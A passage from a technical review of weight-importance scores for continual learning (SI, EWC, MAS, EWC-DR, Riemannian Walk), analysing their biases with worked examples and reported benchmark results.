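| True half-curvature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SI score, $\xi=0.1$ | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| SI score, $\xi=0.001$ | 0.34 | 160 |

Both weights should get the same protection. With the smaller damping term, the second gets about 470 times as much as the first and 320 times as much as it should, so training on a later task could hardly change it. The damping term keeps the second score finite, but its value is largely arbitrary.

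A damping term of about 0.9 would make the two scores equal here, but that value doesn't work as a general setting because it depends on the scale of the weights. If all distances were ten times as large and the losses unchanged, the damping term would have to be a hundred times as large. Increasing the damping term also worsens the underrating of pretrained weights.

How often this happens in real networks is uncertain. Lan and colleagues found that a weight in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average. Net displacement is a poor measure of how much such a weight moved, but a weight can reverse often without returning to its starting value.

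SI already stores the sum and the displacement, so one can easily detect the fault by repeating the final division with a damping term ten times larger and ten times smaller. If the highest scores change greatly and belong to weights with very small displacements, those scores reflect the damping term more than the loss. Capping the scores, as Maltoni and Lomonaco did, limits the error but leaves the affected weights at the top of the ranking.

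Another possibility is to change the denominator. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) divides by the sum of the squared steps, which does not vanish when a weight returns to its starting value. It does this to update the scores continuously without task boundaries, rather than to repair this fault. As a repair, it has a serious drawback under plain gradient descent, because every weight gets the same score, $1/\eta$, apart from the effects of damping and the slow decay that this variant applies to the numerator. Each step is $-\eta g$, so the numerator is $\eta\sum g^2$ and the denominator is $\eta^2\sum g^2$.

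Dividing by the square of the total distance travelled works better in the example, where it gives 0.34 and 0.35. In a real network, though, noise makes weights jitter, which lengthens their paths. The simplest fix is to drop the division, as Benzing's SOS score does.

### Large batches

Removing noise from SI's sum made SI protect old tasks less well in Benzing's tests. Larger batches also reduce noise, so they should weaken SI's protection too. Going from 256 to 2,048 examples per batch cuts the noise variance to an eighth.

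In the earlier Adam example, two weights had the same true gradient, but SI gave the noisier one a score of 0.109 and the other 0.078. A batch eight times larger cuts the noise variance to an eighth and changes the scores to 0.061 and 0.096, which reverses their order. The empirical Fisher doesn't depend on the batch size.

Benzing tested the prediction by training with both batch sizes. The figures are average accuracy in per cent:

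| | Permuted MNIST, batch 256 | Permuted MNIST, batch 2,048 | Split CIFAR-10/100, batch 256 | Split CIFAR-10/100, batch 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 96.2 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| SOS | 97.3 | 97.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The standard errors were at most 0.3 points, so the gap of 4.4 points on CIFAR is not due to chance. Changing the batch size required other changes. On MNIST, Benzing raised the learning rate eightfold. On CIFAR the same increase made training diverge, so Benzing left the learning rate unchanged but trained the last five tasks for 600 epochs instead of 60, because each epoch now contained only two updates. SI and SOS both trained under these conditions, so the conditions alone cannot explain why only SI lost accuracy.

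The loss of noise may not be the whole explanation either. With batches of 256, the variant of SI without the noise bias still reached 72.5 per cent on CIFAR, better than ordinary SI with batches of 2,048.

The SOS in the large-batch columns is not the simple version either. Squaring the gradient of a large batch mostly measures the true gradient, which averaging does not shrink. Benzing therefore subtracted the gradients of two independent batches before squaring. With $g$ for the true gradient, $n$ and $n'$ for the noise in the two batches, $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance of a single example and $b$ for the batch size,

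$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl((g+n)-(g+n')\bigr)^2\Bigr]=\frac{2\sigma^2}{b}$$

The true gradient cancels, and the remainder is proportional to the empirical Fisher as long as the noise in single-example gradients is much larger than the true gradient. Benzing found that SOS needed this correction to match its small-batch accuracy. The correction doubled the number of gradient computations, though splitting each existing batch in half would avoid that.

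A batch can be larger than it appears because some training code combines several microbatches, smaller groups of examples that the hardware processes one after another. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), SI accumulates the gradients of several microbatches before each optimiser step, so the noise in SI's sum depends on the size of the combined batch.

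As batches grow, SI's total comes closer to the real decrease in the loss. The score therefore looks better by its original standard, even though it protects old tasks less well.

### The optimiser and the learning-rate schedule

Under stochastic gradient descent, SI roughly sums the squared batch gradients over training, each multiplied by the learning rate at that step. If the learning rate falls over time, early gradients count for more. The Fisher depends only on gradients at the end of training.

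Suppose the learning rate drops to a tenth halfway through. One weight has a squared gradient of 1 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, and another has the reverse. Per pair of steps, and in units of the initial learning rate, their sums are

$$1\times1+0.1\times0.1=1.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times0.1+0.1\times1=0.2$$

SI's sum is five times larger for the first weight than for the second, although the second has ten times the squared gradient by the end of training. With a constant learning rate, the two sums would be equal.

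Some optimisers divide each gradient by a running average of its square, whereas Adam divides by the square root of that average. With these optimisers, SI's increment at each step is the squared gradient divided by its running average. This averages about 1 for every weight, so the sums don't distinguish important weights from unimportant ones. Benzing describes the resulting importance as constant across weights. Strictly, this holds only if the damping term is large. If it is small, SI still divides by the squared displacement and gives the least protection to the weights that moved furthest.

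This dependence follows from the formula, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. *A continual learning survey* used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and cut the learning rate tenfold after five epochs without improved validation accuracy. On ten tasks from Tiny ImageNet in random order, SI reached 33.9 per cent, compared with 42.4 for EWC and 46.9 for MAS. Benzing suggests that the falling learning rate may be responsible. Rerunning the experiment with a constant rate would test this. Using stochastic gradient descent with momentum did not reduce SI's accuracy in Benzing's own trial on permuted MNIST, so changing the optimiser does not necessarily harm SI in itself.

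A user can check whether the training path has distorted the importance estimates by training twice with different schedules and comparing how the two runs rank the weights. If the rankings disagree, an average of recent squared gradients, or the Fisher information at the end of training, is a safer measure of importance.

### A strong penalty from earlier tasks

The negative sums that SI clips come from the penalty. Suppose the current task's loss has a gradient of −1, so raising the weight would help, while the penalty pulls the weight back towards its anchor with a gradient of 3. Plain gradient descent changes the weight by $-2\eta$, and SI's sum changes by

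$$-(-1)(-2\eta)=-2\eta$$

The weight clearly affects the current task, yet its score for that task falls.

Benzing found many negative sums on the second to sixth CIFAR tasks but none on the first, which has no penalty. The share of negative sums in each task is therefore a direct sign of the problem. Clipping them to zero, as *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* also does, preserves the weights' protection for earlier tasks but adds none for the new one.

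There is little evidence that this lowers accuracy. SI did best on CIFAR with re-initialisation between tasks, even though re-initialising makes the penalty pull harder. Ehret and colleagues left the penalty out of the recorded update, and it made no noticeable difference. Where negative sums are common, a weaker penalty should reduce them. SOS cannot produce them because it squares the gradient of the task loss.

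### Short and easy tasks

SI adds a term at every training step and never divides the sum by the number of steps. In iNaturalist, the fungi task has 645 training images and the bird task has 65,897. With the same number of epochs, the bird task would take about a hundred times as many steps and produce a much larger sum. An easy task can also end up with a small sum because its gradients shrink quickly.

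Benzing predicted from this that average accuracy would be lower, and forgetting higher, when easy tasks come first. SI gives those easy tasks too little protection, so the network forgets them. When hard tasks come first, SI protects them too strongly, but the network can still learn the easy tasks that follow.

The experiments in *A continual learning survey* offer a comparison. They divided Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes, each with 8,000 training images, and ranked the tasks by accuracy on held-out images. For the standard network, with the task named at test time, the results were:

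| | Easy first: accuracy (%) | Easy first: forgetting (points) | Hard first: accuracy (%) | Hard first: forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 33.4 | 14.3 | 40.8 | 2.6 |
| EWC | 34.1 | 13.3 | 41.8 | 1.5 |
| MAS | 44.0 | 1.3 | 42.0 | 0.1 |

SI behaves as predicted, and Benzing calls the match striking. EWC shows the same pattern just as clearly, though Benzing says other methods do not. EWC computes its scores after training, so a sum that grows with the number of steps can't explain its result. One possible shared cause, also a conjecture, is that gradients are small by the end of an easy task, which lowers both scores. Van de Ven and Tolias gave that reason for EWC's very small Fisher values on Split MNIST.

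Other results from the same experiments weaken the case further. With tasks in random order, SI reached 33.9 per cent accuracy with 15.8 points of forgetting, no better than with easy tasks first. In the deepest network, SI was slightly more accurate with easy tasks first, at 24.6 per cent compared with 23.0. The experimenters judged the effect of task order insignificant across all the methods.

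The experimenters attribute SI's weakness on Tiny ImageNet to overfitting. With SI, the standard network averaged 98.4 per cent accuracy on training images and 49.5 per cent on validation images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised SI's final accuracy from 33.9 to 43.2 per cent. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, raised it to 39.7 per cent. They suggest that both methods stabilise the training path and so improve the importance scores.

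The dropout result only weakly supports this, because dropout also raised the accuracy of the network trained without any penalty, from 21.3 to 29.2. The weight-decay result is more specific to SI, because weight decay lowered that network's accuracy by about two points.

The iNaturalist results have several possible explanations. SI's accuracy on earlier tasks was very unstable when the sequence began with amphibians, a task with 5,319 training images, but SI was competitive with EWC and MAS when the sequence began with birds. A small first task leads to more overfitting, as the experimenters argue, but it also means fewer training steps and, because this network was pretrained, probably smaller weight changes.

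Comparing each task's total score with its number of training steps would show whether the length of a task affects its scores. Dividing each total by the number of steps would remove the most direct effect of length. Benzing recommends SOS, which uses a properly normalised average, but leaves the tests to future work. A decisive test would keep the easy tasks first, scale every task's scores to the same total, and check whether forgetting falls.

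### Computing the path integral accurately

SI estimates each weight's contribution crudely, which might seem to explain several of these failures. Loss change allocation, the more accurate calculation by Lan and colleagues, removes nearly all of that error. Its totals matched the real change in loss to within 0.3 per cent.

That accuracy takes a lot of computation. On one GPU, computing the gradients for a single training step took 0.4 seconds for an MNIST network with 84,060 weights and 36 to 42 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network with 1.4 million.

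Versions that need less computation lose much of the accuracy. Lan and colleagues also tried computing the full gradient only at the start of each step. This first-order sum overstated the fall in the loss by between 75 and 4,250 per cent, with an excess of at least 900 per cent on CIFAR-10. The error comes from the curvature of the loss within each step. Batch noise can't explain it, because these gradients covered the whole training set. Benzing proposes the unbiased variant of SI as a less computationally demanding substitute for loss change allocation, but that variant is also first-order and has the same error. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also used the first-order approximation when applying loss change allocation to translation models.

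Barely more than half of the weights help in an average step, and this share hardly depends on the training settings. For the residual network, it stayed between 50.3 and 51.6 per cent across all the learning rates, momentum settings and batch sizes at which the network still learned well. Batches of 5,000 images, a tenth of the training data, raised it to 56.2 per cent but made test performance much worse.

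Part of the reason is that weights swing back and forth across a valley in the loss. A weight's movement towards the lowest point reduces the loss, but momentum then carries the weight past that point, and the loss rises again.

Whole layers can also raise the loss during training. In the residual network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers did so consistently across ten runs. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer lagged slightly behind the others. When they reduced its momentum so that it responded to more recent gradients, it began to lower the loss, and the neighbouring layers lowered it less.

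This is a problem for SI's basic idea as well as its estimate. Even if SI measured each weight's contribution accurately, many weights in those two layers would have negative sums, and clipping would set their importance to zero. Yet every image passes through both layers, so a later task that overwrote them would damage performance on the earlier task.

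## When output sensitivity and the Fisher information misjudge weights

EWC and MAS compute their scores after training, so the training path does not directly distort them, but they have other faults. Liu and Chang argue that EWC protects too little, because the Fisher information shrinks towards zero when a network predicts confidently. They argue that MAS protects too much, because it restricts weights that affect only classes the network has already ruled out. Each argument holds for only some versions of the scores. A score can also be wrong because it comes from too few examples, which calls for a different remedy.

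### Both faults in the last layer

A classifier's last layer multiplies the activations $h_j$ of the layer below by weights $w_{kj}$ and adds them up, which gives one logit for each class:

$$z_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k-y_k$. Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A small change in $w_{kj}$ changes the logit by $h_j$ times as much, so the squared gradient for one example is

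$$(p_k-y_k)^2\,h_j^2$$

Liu and Chang call the average of this quantity the Fisher, but it uses the dataset's labels, so it is the empirical Fisher. If the network gives the correct class a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, this quantity is $\varepsilon^2h_j^2$ for that class's weights. The true Fisher averages over labels drawn from the model, which gives $p_k(1-p_k)\,h_j^2$, or roughly $\varepsilon h_j^2$ for the top class. When $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the empirical Fisher drops to a hundredth of its earlier value and the true Fisher to about a ninth.

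For MAS on logits, the derivative of the squared norm gives

$$2\,|z_k|\,|h_j|$$

This score contains no probabilities, so it does not vanish as the network becomes confident. But $|z_k|$ is also large when a logit is very negative, where the class has almost no probability. The score then protects the weights that produce that logit. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection, since small changes to the logit hardly affect the prediction and the network could use those weights for new tasks.

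They derive both faults only for the last layer and expect them to carry over to earlier layers through the chain rule. But a weight in an earlier layer affects every logit, so its score mixes terms from all classes, and some of those terms can cancel. In task-incremental tests that leave old output layers untouched, the faults can matter only indirectly, through the earlier layers.

### One prediction under four scores

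Suppose the three logits are 4, −3 and 0.5, the first class is correct, and $h_j=1$. The probabilities are 0.970, 0.0009 and 0.029. The scores for the weights into each class are:

| | Logit 4 (correct) | Logit −3 | Logit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS on logits | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| True Fisher | 0.029 | 0.0009 | 0.028 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.0009 | 0.0000008 | 0.0009 |
| MAS on probabilities | 0.055 | 0.0017 | 0.053 |

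MAS on logits protects the weights of the least likely class six times as strongly as those of the third class, the only serious competitor to the top class. The true Fisher and MAS on probabilities instead give the top class and the third class nearly equal scores, and the least likely class about a thirtieth as much.

Over-protection is therefore a fault of MAS on logits, whereas MAS on probabilities has the same fault as EWC. If the first logit rises from 4 to 8, the top class's score doubles under MAS on logits but falls to about a fiftieth of its previous value under both MAS on probabilities and the true Fisher.

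Protecting a very negative logit can be useful. In the example, the second class would overtake the first if its logit rose by more than 7, and training on a new task can move the weights enough to cause this. The Fisher information measures only the effect of small changes, so a penalty based on it would do little to prevent such a large one.

The logit version is also open to Benzing's objection that adding a constant to every logit changes the scores but no prediction. Adding 3 changes the scores from 8, 6 and 1 to 14, 0 and 7. Subtracting 4 instead changes them to 0, 14 and 7, which leaves the correct class's weights unprotected.

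Large shifts of this kind may be uncommon in practice. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss add up to zero across classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors. Adam scales each weight's step separately, so the sum can change, yet Benzing's networks, which were trained with Adam, reached similar accuracy with either version of MAS.

### When a vanishing Fisher does harm

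A larger penalty strength can make up for scores that all shrink by the same factor, but not for scores that shrink unevenly. Suppose one feature is active only on images that the network classifies with probability 0.99, and another is active equally often, but only on images classified with probability 0.9. The empirical Fisher protects the first feature's weights a hundred times less than the second's, and the true Fisher about nine times less, even though forgetting either group of images would lower accuracy equally.

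Some difference in importance is justified, because a confident prediction can survive a larger change. In a two-class network, the logit has to move by 4.6 to overturn a probability of 0.99 and by 2.2 to overturn one of 0.9. For a quadratic penalty to be equally large at those two points, the importance for the 0.99 prediction would have to be about a quarter of that for the 0.9 prediction. By this standard, the true Fisher exaggerates the ratio by a factor of two and the empirical Fisher by a factor of more than twenty.

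*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) uses squared gradients of the loss on small batches as its EWC scores. When the researchers computed these scores after training had converged, the penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. They instead computed the scores at epoch 10 of each training phase, while the gradients were still sizeable.

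This makes the penalty active, but the scores then describe weights that later epochs change. A larger penalty strength would have been worth trying first. With a squared-error loss, the true Fisher would also have avoided the problem, because it depends on how the output responds to each weight, not on the size of the remaining errors.

### Logits reversal

Liu and Chang's remedy changes one step of EWC. After training on a task, they reverse the sign of every logit, compute the cross-entropy loss from the reversed logits, and use its squared gradients as importance. Training itself uses the ordinary logits. They call the method EWC-DR, for "EWC Done Right". The reversed probabilities and the resulting last-layer score are

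$$\tilde p_k=\frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_m e^{-z_m}},\qquad (y_k-\tilde p_k)^2\,h_j^2$$

A large logit for the correct class makes its reversed probability almost zero. The bracket is then close to 1, so the score for the correct class stays large instead of vanishing as the network becomes more confident.

Liu and Chang also state that the reversed probabilities of the wrong classes remain small, so that the correct class dominates the scores. The example above contradicts this. The reversed logits are −4, 3 and −0.5, and the scores are 0.998 for the correct class, 0.94 for the class with logit −3, and 0.0009 for the class with logit 0.5. The class with logit −3 gets nearly as much protection as the correct one, while the closest competitor, with logit 0.5, gets almost none. Liu and Chang criticized MAS for protecting the most negative logit in the same way.

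Under both the ordinary and the reversed loss, the gradients with respect to the wrong classes' logits add up to the same size as the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit. The ordinary loss concentrates their total on the wrong class with the highest logit, and the reversed loss concentrates it on the wrong class with the lowest.

The claim does hold when there are many wrong classes with similar logits. With 99 of them, each has a reversed probability of about 0.01 and a score of about 0.0001. But a single outlier can make it fail. If 98 wrong classes have a logit of 0 and one has a logit of −5, the outlier's reversed probability is 0.60 and its score is 0.36.

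Liu and Chang's supplement contains scores from a real network. For CIFAR-100 training images of class 2, they averaged the last-layer importances and summed them for each of five classes:

| | EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 (correct) | 0.219 | 25.48 | 41.38 |
| Class 0 | 0.003 | 14.44 | 5.30 |
| Class 1 | 0.013 | 8.53 | 6.55 |
| Class 3 | 0.136 | 10.26 | 2.51 |
| Class 4 | 0.018 | 18.08 | 11.12 |

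EWC-DR still gives class 4 about a quarter of the correct class's score, compared with about 70 per cent under MAS. EWC's scores are tiny, but it looks much better when they are compared as proportions. The correct class has 56 per cent of the total under EWC, 62 per cent under EWC-DR and 33 per cent under MAS. EWC and EWC-DR differ most obviously in scale. The correct class's score is about 190 times larger with reversal, but a larger penalty strength could make up that difference.

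The code in the supplement also departs from the derivation. It squares the gradient of a whole batch, so contributions from different examples can cancel. For example, a batch might be balanced across many classes, with similar logits for the wrong classes and a feature that is equally active on every image. For the weight from that feature to a given class, the gradients from that class's images roughly cancel the summed gradients from all the other images. The weight then gets a score near zero, which it would not if each example's gradient were squared first.

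### How well logits reversal works

Liu and Chang tested EWC-DR mainly in the class-incremental setting, where importance scores had not helped on Split MNIST. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from scratch. It learned either half of the classes first and the rest in ten small tasks, or all of them in ten tasks of equal size. The table gives accuracy in per cent over all classes after the last task, averaged over three runs. Online EWC is a version of EWC that keeps one running total of importance and gradually discounts older tasks.

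| | CIFAR-100, large first task | CIFAR-100, equal tasks | ImageNet subset, large first task | ImageNet subset, equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 11.3 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| EWC | 11.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Online EWC | 26.4 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| MAS | 29.1 | 23.4 | 13.7 | 24.4 |
| EWC-DR | 44.9 | 29.4 | 58.9 | 35.0 |

EWC-DR also came first on Tiny ImageNet, scoring 31.4 per cent after a large first task and 21.5 per cent with tasks of equal size, while EWC scored 7.0 and 11.4 per cent. Its lead was largest after a large first task, when a single round of scoring covered most of what the network had to remember.

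In the vision-language test, a pretrained model that processes images and text together learned four tasks in sequence: answering questions about images (VQAv2), checking statements about pairs of photographs (NLVR2), judging whether an image supports a sentence (SNLI-VE), and answering questions that need common sense (VCR). After the last task, accuracy in per cent was:

| | VQAv2 | NLVR2 | SNLI-VE | VCR | Average |
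|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 18.7 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 59.3 | 43.0 |
| EWC-DR | 33.6 | 66.5 | 50.9 | 59.4 | 52.6 |

On NLVR2, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, the network trained with EWC lost 91 per cent of the accuracy it had gained by learning the task, and the one trained with EWC-DR lost 27 per cent. Both learned each new task about equally well, so EWC-DR improved retention without impairing new learning.

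These gains are large, but EWC's penalty seems to have had little effect in the comparison. On CIFAR-100 with ten equal tasks, a network that remembered only the last task would score at most 10 per cent, and EWC scored 10.6. Liu and Chang's supplement tests penalty strengths from 1,000 to 50,000 for EWC-DR, with the best results between about 10,000 and 20,000, but not for EWC. They used PyCIL, the library whose EWC code squares batch gradients and so tends to need a much larger strength. For the vision-language test, they kept an existing benchmark's settings. If those included the penalty strength, EWC-DR's larger importance scores also made its penalty stronger.

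Part of the improvement may therefore come from scale rather than from dividing protection better among the weights. Comparing the two methods, each at its own best penalty strength, would show whether it does.

Wiest compared the best configuration of each method in a separate study, and the results were less favourable to EWC-DR. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual pictures of ImageNet's classes, EWC-DR scored 56.9 per cent and EWC 59.8. On TRACE, a sequence of language tasks, both scored 59.7. EWC-DR was clearly better only on an image-segmentation test, where it scored 0.31 and EWC scored 0.09, barely better than training without a penalty.

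Liu and Chang describe EWC-DR as a competitive baseline, not the state of the art. For one random seed on CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, its accuracy averaged over all training stages was 49.6 per cent. FeTrIL and PASS, two newer methods that also store no old images, both reached about 52 per cent.

### Well-fitted and mislabelled examples

Wiest's explanation of the vanishing scores applies to any differentiable loss, whereas reversing logits makes sense only for a classifier. The empirical Fisher weights each old example by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output. Examples that the network fits well have small gradients there, so they barely count, although later training can still make the network forget them.

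The corresponding remedy divides each example's squared gradients by that squared size plus a small damping constant. On the three-logit example, without damping, the scores become 0.51, 0.0004 and 0.48. They no longer vanish but keep the empirical Fisher's proportions, so the unlikely class's logit remains nearly free to change. In a test with penalty strengths chosen on validation data, this normalisation raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 3.1). It made little difference on TRACE.

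The same weighting makes the empirical Fisher sensitive to wrong labels. Wiest trained a small two-class network on 512 points after flipping some of the labels, and repeated this with 20 seeds. With 5 per cent of the labels flipped, the mislabelled points supplied 78 per cent of the summed diagonal of the empirical Fisher, but only 5 per cent after normalisation. A penalty built from the unnormalised scores would mostly protect the network's behaviour on the mislabelled points. The true Fisher doesn't use the dataset's labels, so wrong labels affect it only through the trained weights.

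### How the way of computing the Fisher changes EWC

Van de Ven compared five ways to compute the Fisher, training the networks for 2,000 steps per task with Adam. The table adds the Split MNIST accuracies and the training times to the CIFAR results mentioned earlier. Accuracies are for each version's best penalty strength.

| How the Fisher was computed | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Total CIFAR training time (s) |
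|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| One sampled label per example | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Dataset labels (empirical Fisher) | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Dataset labels, squared by batch | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

On Split MNIST, the method of computing the Fisher information hardly affected the best accuracy. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact calculation with 500 examples was faster and slightly more accurate than using a sampled label or the dataset's label with all the examples. Van de Ven therefore recommends using fewer examples when time is short, while still computing the sum over classes exactly.

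Confident predictions help explain why the exact sum needs so few examples. The earlier two-class network has a true Fisher of 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99. If the calculation samples one label per example, 99 draws in 100 give the likely label and a squared gradient of 0.0001. The remaining draw gives the unlikely label and a squared gradient of 0.98, which accounts for almost all of the Fisher.

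With ten examples, the chance of seeing at least one such draw is about 10 per cent, so the estimate is usually far too small and occasionally far too large. With 200 examples, its standard error is still about 70 per cent of the true value. The exact calculation removes this source of noise by weighting both labels by their probabilities for every example.

Peire and colleagues, working with recordings of the brain's electrical activity, needed about 500 examples for the empirical Fisher to come close to the true one. This figure may not apply to other networks, because a larger sample cannot close the gap between the dataset's labels and the network's predictions. Peire and colleagues add that noise and a badly specified model can make even the true Fisher a poor measure of curvature.

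### Sampling error or a biased measure

If a score is noisy, more examples will improve it. If the score measures the wrong thing, they will not. Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, separated the two by shrinking the scores, which means pulling each one part of the way towards the average of its group:

$$\tilde\Omega_i=(1-\beta)\,\Omega_i+\beta\,\bar\Omega$$

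Here $\bar\Omega$ is the average over one weight matrix or bias vector, and $\beta$ sets how far each score moves toward that average. With $\beta=0.25$, scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4 become 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 3.25. The total stays the same, but every weight now carries some penalty for changing. If shrinking helps only because the scores are noisy, the gain should disappear as the number of examples grows, but it should remain if shrinking corrects a bias in the measure.

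The idea came from dendritic nanotubes, thin tubes that connect neighbouring neurons. Aryal imitated them with temporary links that exchange importance between hidden units. Random links helped significantly, but links between units that were active together did not. Random links move each unit's importance, on average, towards the mean of its layer, so they indirectly shrink the scores towards that mean. Shrinking them directly gave almost the same accuracy.

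The main test used 20 permuted MNIST tasks, a small network and ten seeds. EWC drew one label from the model's predictions for each example, and MAS used the logits. The gains below are in percentage points, for $\beta=0.25$:

| Examples per task | EWC accuracy (%) | EWC gain from shrinking | MAS accuracy (%) | MAS gain from shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.7 | +19.6 | 80.2 | +2.1 |
| 50 | 75.8 | +6.2 | 81.6 | +0.9 |
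| 200 | 82.2 | +0.1 | 80.9 | +1.9 |
| 1,000 | 83.2 | −0.4 | 81.5 | +1.1 |

With ten examples, shrinking EWC's scores toward their mean brought accuracy to about 81 per cent, close to what 200 examples gave without shrinking. With 1,000 examples, shrinking no longer helped, and moving the scores halfway to their mean lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. This fits the calculation above, in which a small sample leaves most weights with scores near zero because the informative labels never came up. EWC sampled its labels, so some of the noise came from the labels rather than the choice of images. An exact sum over classes might have removed the label noise without any shrinking.

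MAS needed far fewer examples because its score involves no random labels. Its gain from shrinking, about one point at 1,000 examples, was statistically significant, and Aryal reads it as a sign of bias. MAS scores resemble the square root of the Fisher's and so are already more even, which makes it surprising that evening them out further helps. Shrinking may help by adding a small minimum penalty, which stops weights that score low on every task from drifting far over 20 tasks.

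The evidence for bias is weaker than the evidence for noise in EWC. Aryal chose one penalty strength per method with 200 examples and no shrinking, then used it throughout. Shrinking amounts to mixing in a uniform penalty within each group, so a better-chosen strength might have removed the gain from shrinking. Aryal acknowledges this but did not test a separately tuned mixture.

The result also did not carry over to CIFAR-100. In a five-task test, the network sorted images into 20 broad categories, and each task introduced a new kind of object in every category. Shrinking had no detectable effect on MAS at any sample size. Accuracy stayed near 35 per cent and forgetting was about 31 points in every version, so the penalty may have been too weak for changes in the scores to matter.

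The EWC results for that benchmark are still missing. A numerical overflow spoiled the variance estimates when the first example had a gradient close to zero, and Aryal is rerunning those cells along with a no-penalty comparison. For now, only the permuted MNIST results support the finding that shrinking corrects noise in EWC.

Shrinking can also do harm. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks with separate output layers, where forgetting was already small, shrinking with $\beta=0.25$ lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points for EWC, SI and MAS. The shrinking restricted weights that the new tasks would otherwise have used. With only five seeds, none of these differences remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

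Shrinking importance scores all the way to their mean discards too much information. In Aryal's tests on hidden units, full shrinking did 0.9 to 1.6 points worse than no shrinking. Li and colleagues likewise found that EWC did significantly worse when it gave every weight equal importance than when it used the Fisher information.

A standard statistical rule that sets the amount of shrinking from the noise in each score did not solve the problem. For a Fisher estimate from $n$ examples, the variance is

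$$\frac{(\kappa-1)\,F_i^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the gradient, a measure of how much it depends on rare, extreme values. The noise grows with the score itself, so the rule shrinks the highest scores most and takes protection from the weights that need it. With 200 or more examples it cost EWC more than a point. Aryal proposes shrinking the logarithms of the scores instead, which would treat large and small scores alike, but has not tested it.

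### Inputs that do not represent the task

Even a large sample gives misleading scores if its inputs are unrepresentative. Every last-layer score in this section contains the activation $h_j$ as a factor, so if a feature is never active on the chosen inputs, its outgoing weights score zero under MAS, the Fisher and logits reversal, however important they are for the inputs left out. Aljundi and colleagues showed this effect on a real network when they computed MAS scores from a single kind of flower.

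A small random sample does not necessarily have this problem. Ten random images from a balanced set of ten digits miss any given digit about 35 per cent of the time, yet MAS lost only 1.3 points in Aryal's tests when it used ten images instead of 1,000. The digits probably share most of their features, so MAS can find many of the weights one digit needs from images of other digits. Tasks whose classes have less in common lack this protection when the sample misses a class.

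## Methods that combine or replace the original scores

SOS, logits reversal and Aryal's shrinkage each change one step in calculating an existing score. Other researchers have built new scores, at first to avoid EWC's extra pass over the data and later to work without task boundaries. Some of these methods also drop the quadratic penalty and use the score to set each weight's learning rate.

### Dividing by the change in predictions

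Riemannian Walk, which Chaudhry and colleagues published in 2018, adds a Fisher score to a path score like SI's. The Fisher part is a running average of the empirical Fisher, updated from the training batches:

$$F_i\;\leftarrow\;\alpha\,F_i^{\text{batch}}+(1-\alpha)\,F_i$$

This saves the extra pass, and storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues say that the average also keeps information about earlier tasks, but it can keep very little. They set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which taken literally gives the latest batch 90 per cent of the weight. Even if the weights on the latest batch and the previous average were swapped, everything older than 100 updates would make up less than 0.003 per cent of the average. By the end of a task, the running Fisher describes the last stretch of training, where the gradients are small.

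They added the path score for that reason. It is a sum over short intervals, of 10 training steps on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-100:

$$s_i=\sum_t\frac{\Delta L_i(t)}{\tfrac12F_i(t)\,\Delta\theta_i(t)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\Delta L_i$ is the fall in loss that SI would attribute to the weight over the interval, and $\Delta\theta_i$ is how far the weight moved. The denominator approximates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the weight's movement changed the predicted probabilities. The importance is $F_i+s_i$, where both terms are first scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When a task ends, the method averages that task's path score $s_i$ with the one from earlier tasks.

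SI divides once per task, which inflates the scores of weights that move away from their starting values and then return. Dividing after every short interval mostly avoids this.

A drawback of dividing by the change in predictions is that a weight with more influence on the predictions can get a lower path score. Suppose two weights each move by 0.1 and each reduce the loss by 0.1, but their Fisher values are 4 and 1. Without damping, SI scores both at 10. Riemannian Walk divides the loss reduction by 0.02 for the first and 0.005 for the second, which gives path scores of 5 and 20. If the Fisher values and path scores are each divided by their maximum and then added, both weights score 1.25, so the combined score doesn't reflect the difference in their Fisher values.

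Under plain gradient descent this happens to every weight. A step changes the weight by $-\eta g$ and lowers the loss by $\eta g^2$, so with one step per interval and a negligible $\epsilon$, each step adds

$$\frac{\eta g^2}{\tfrac12F\,\eta^2g^2}=\frac{2}{\eta F}$$

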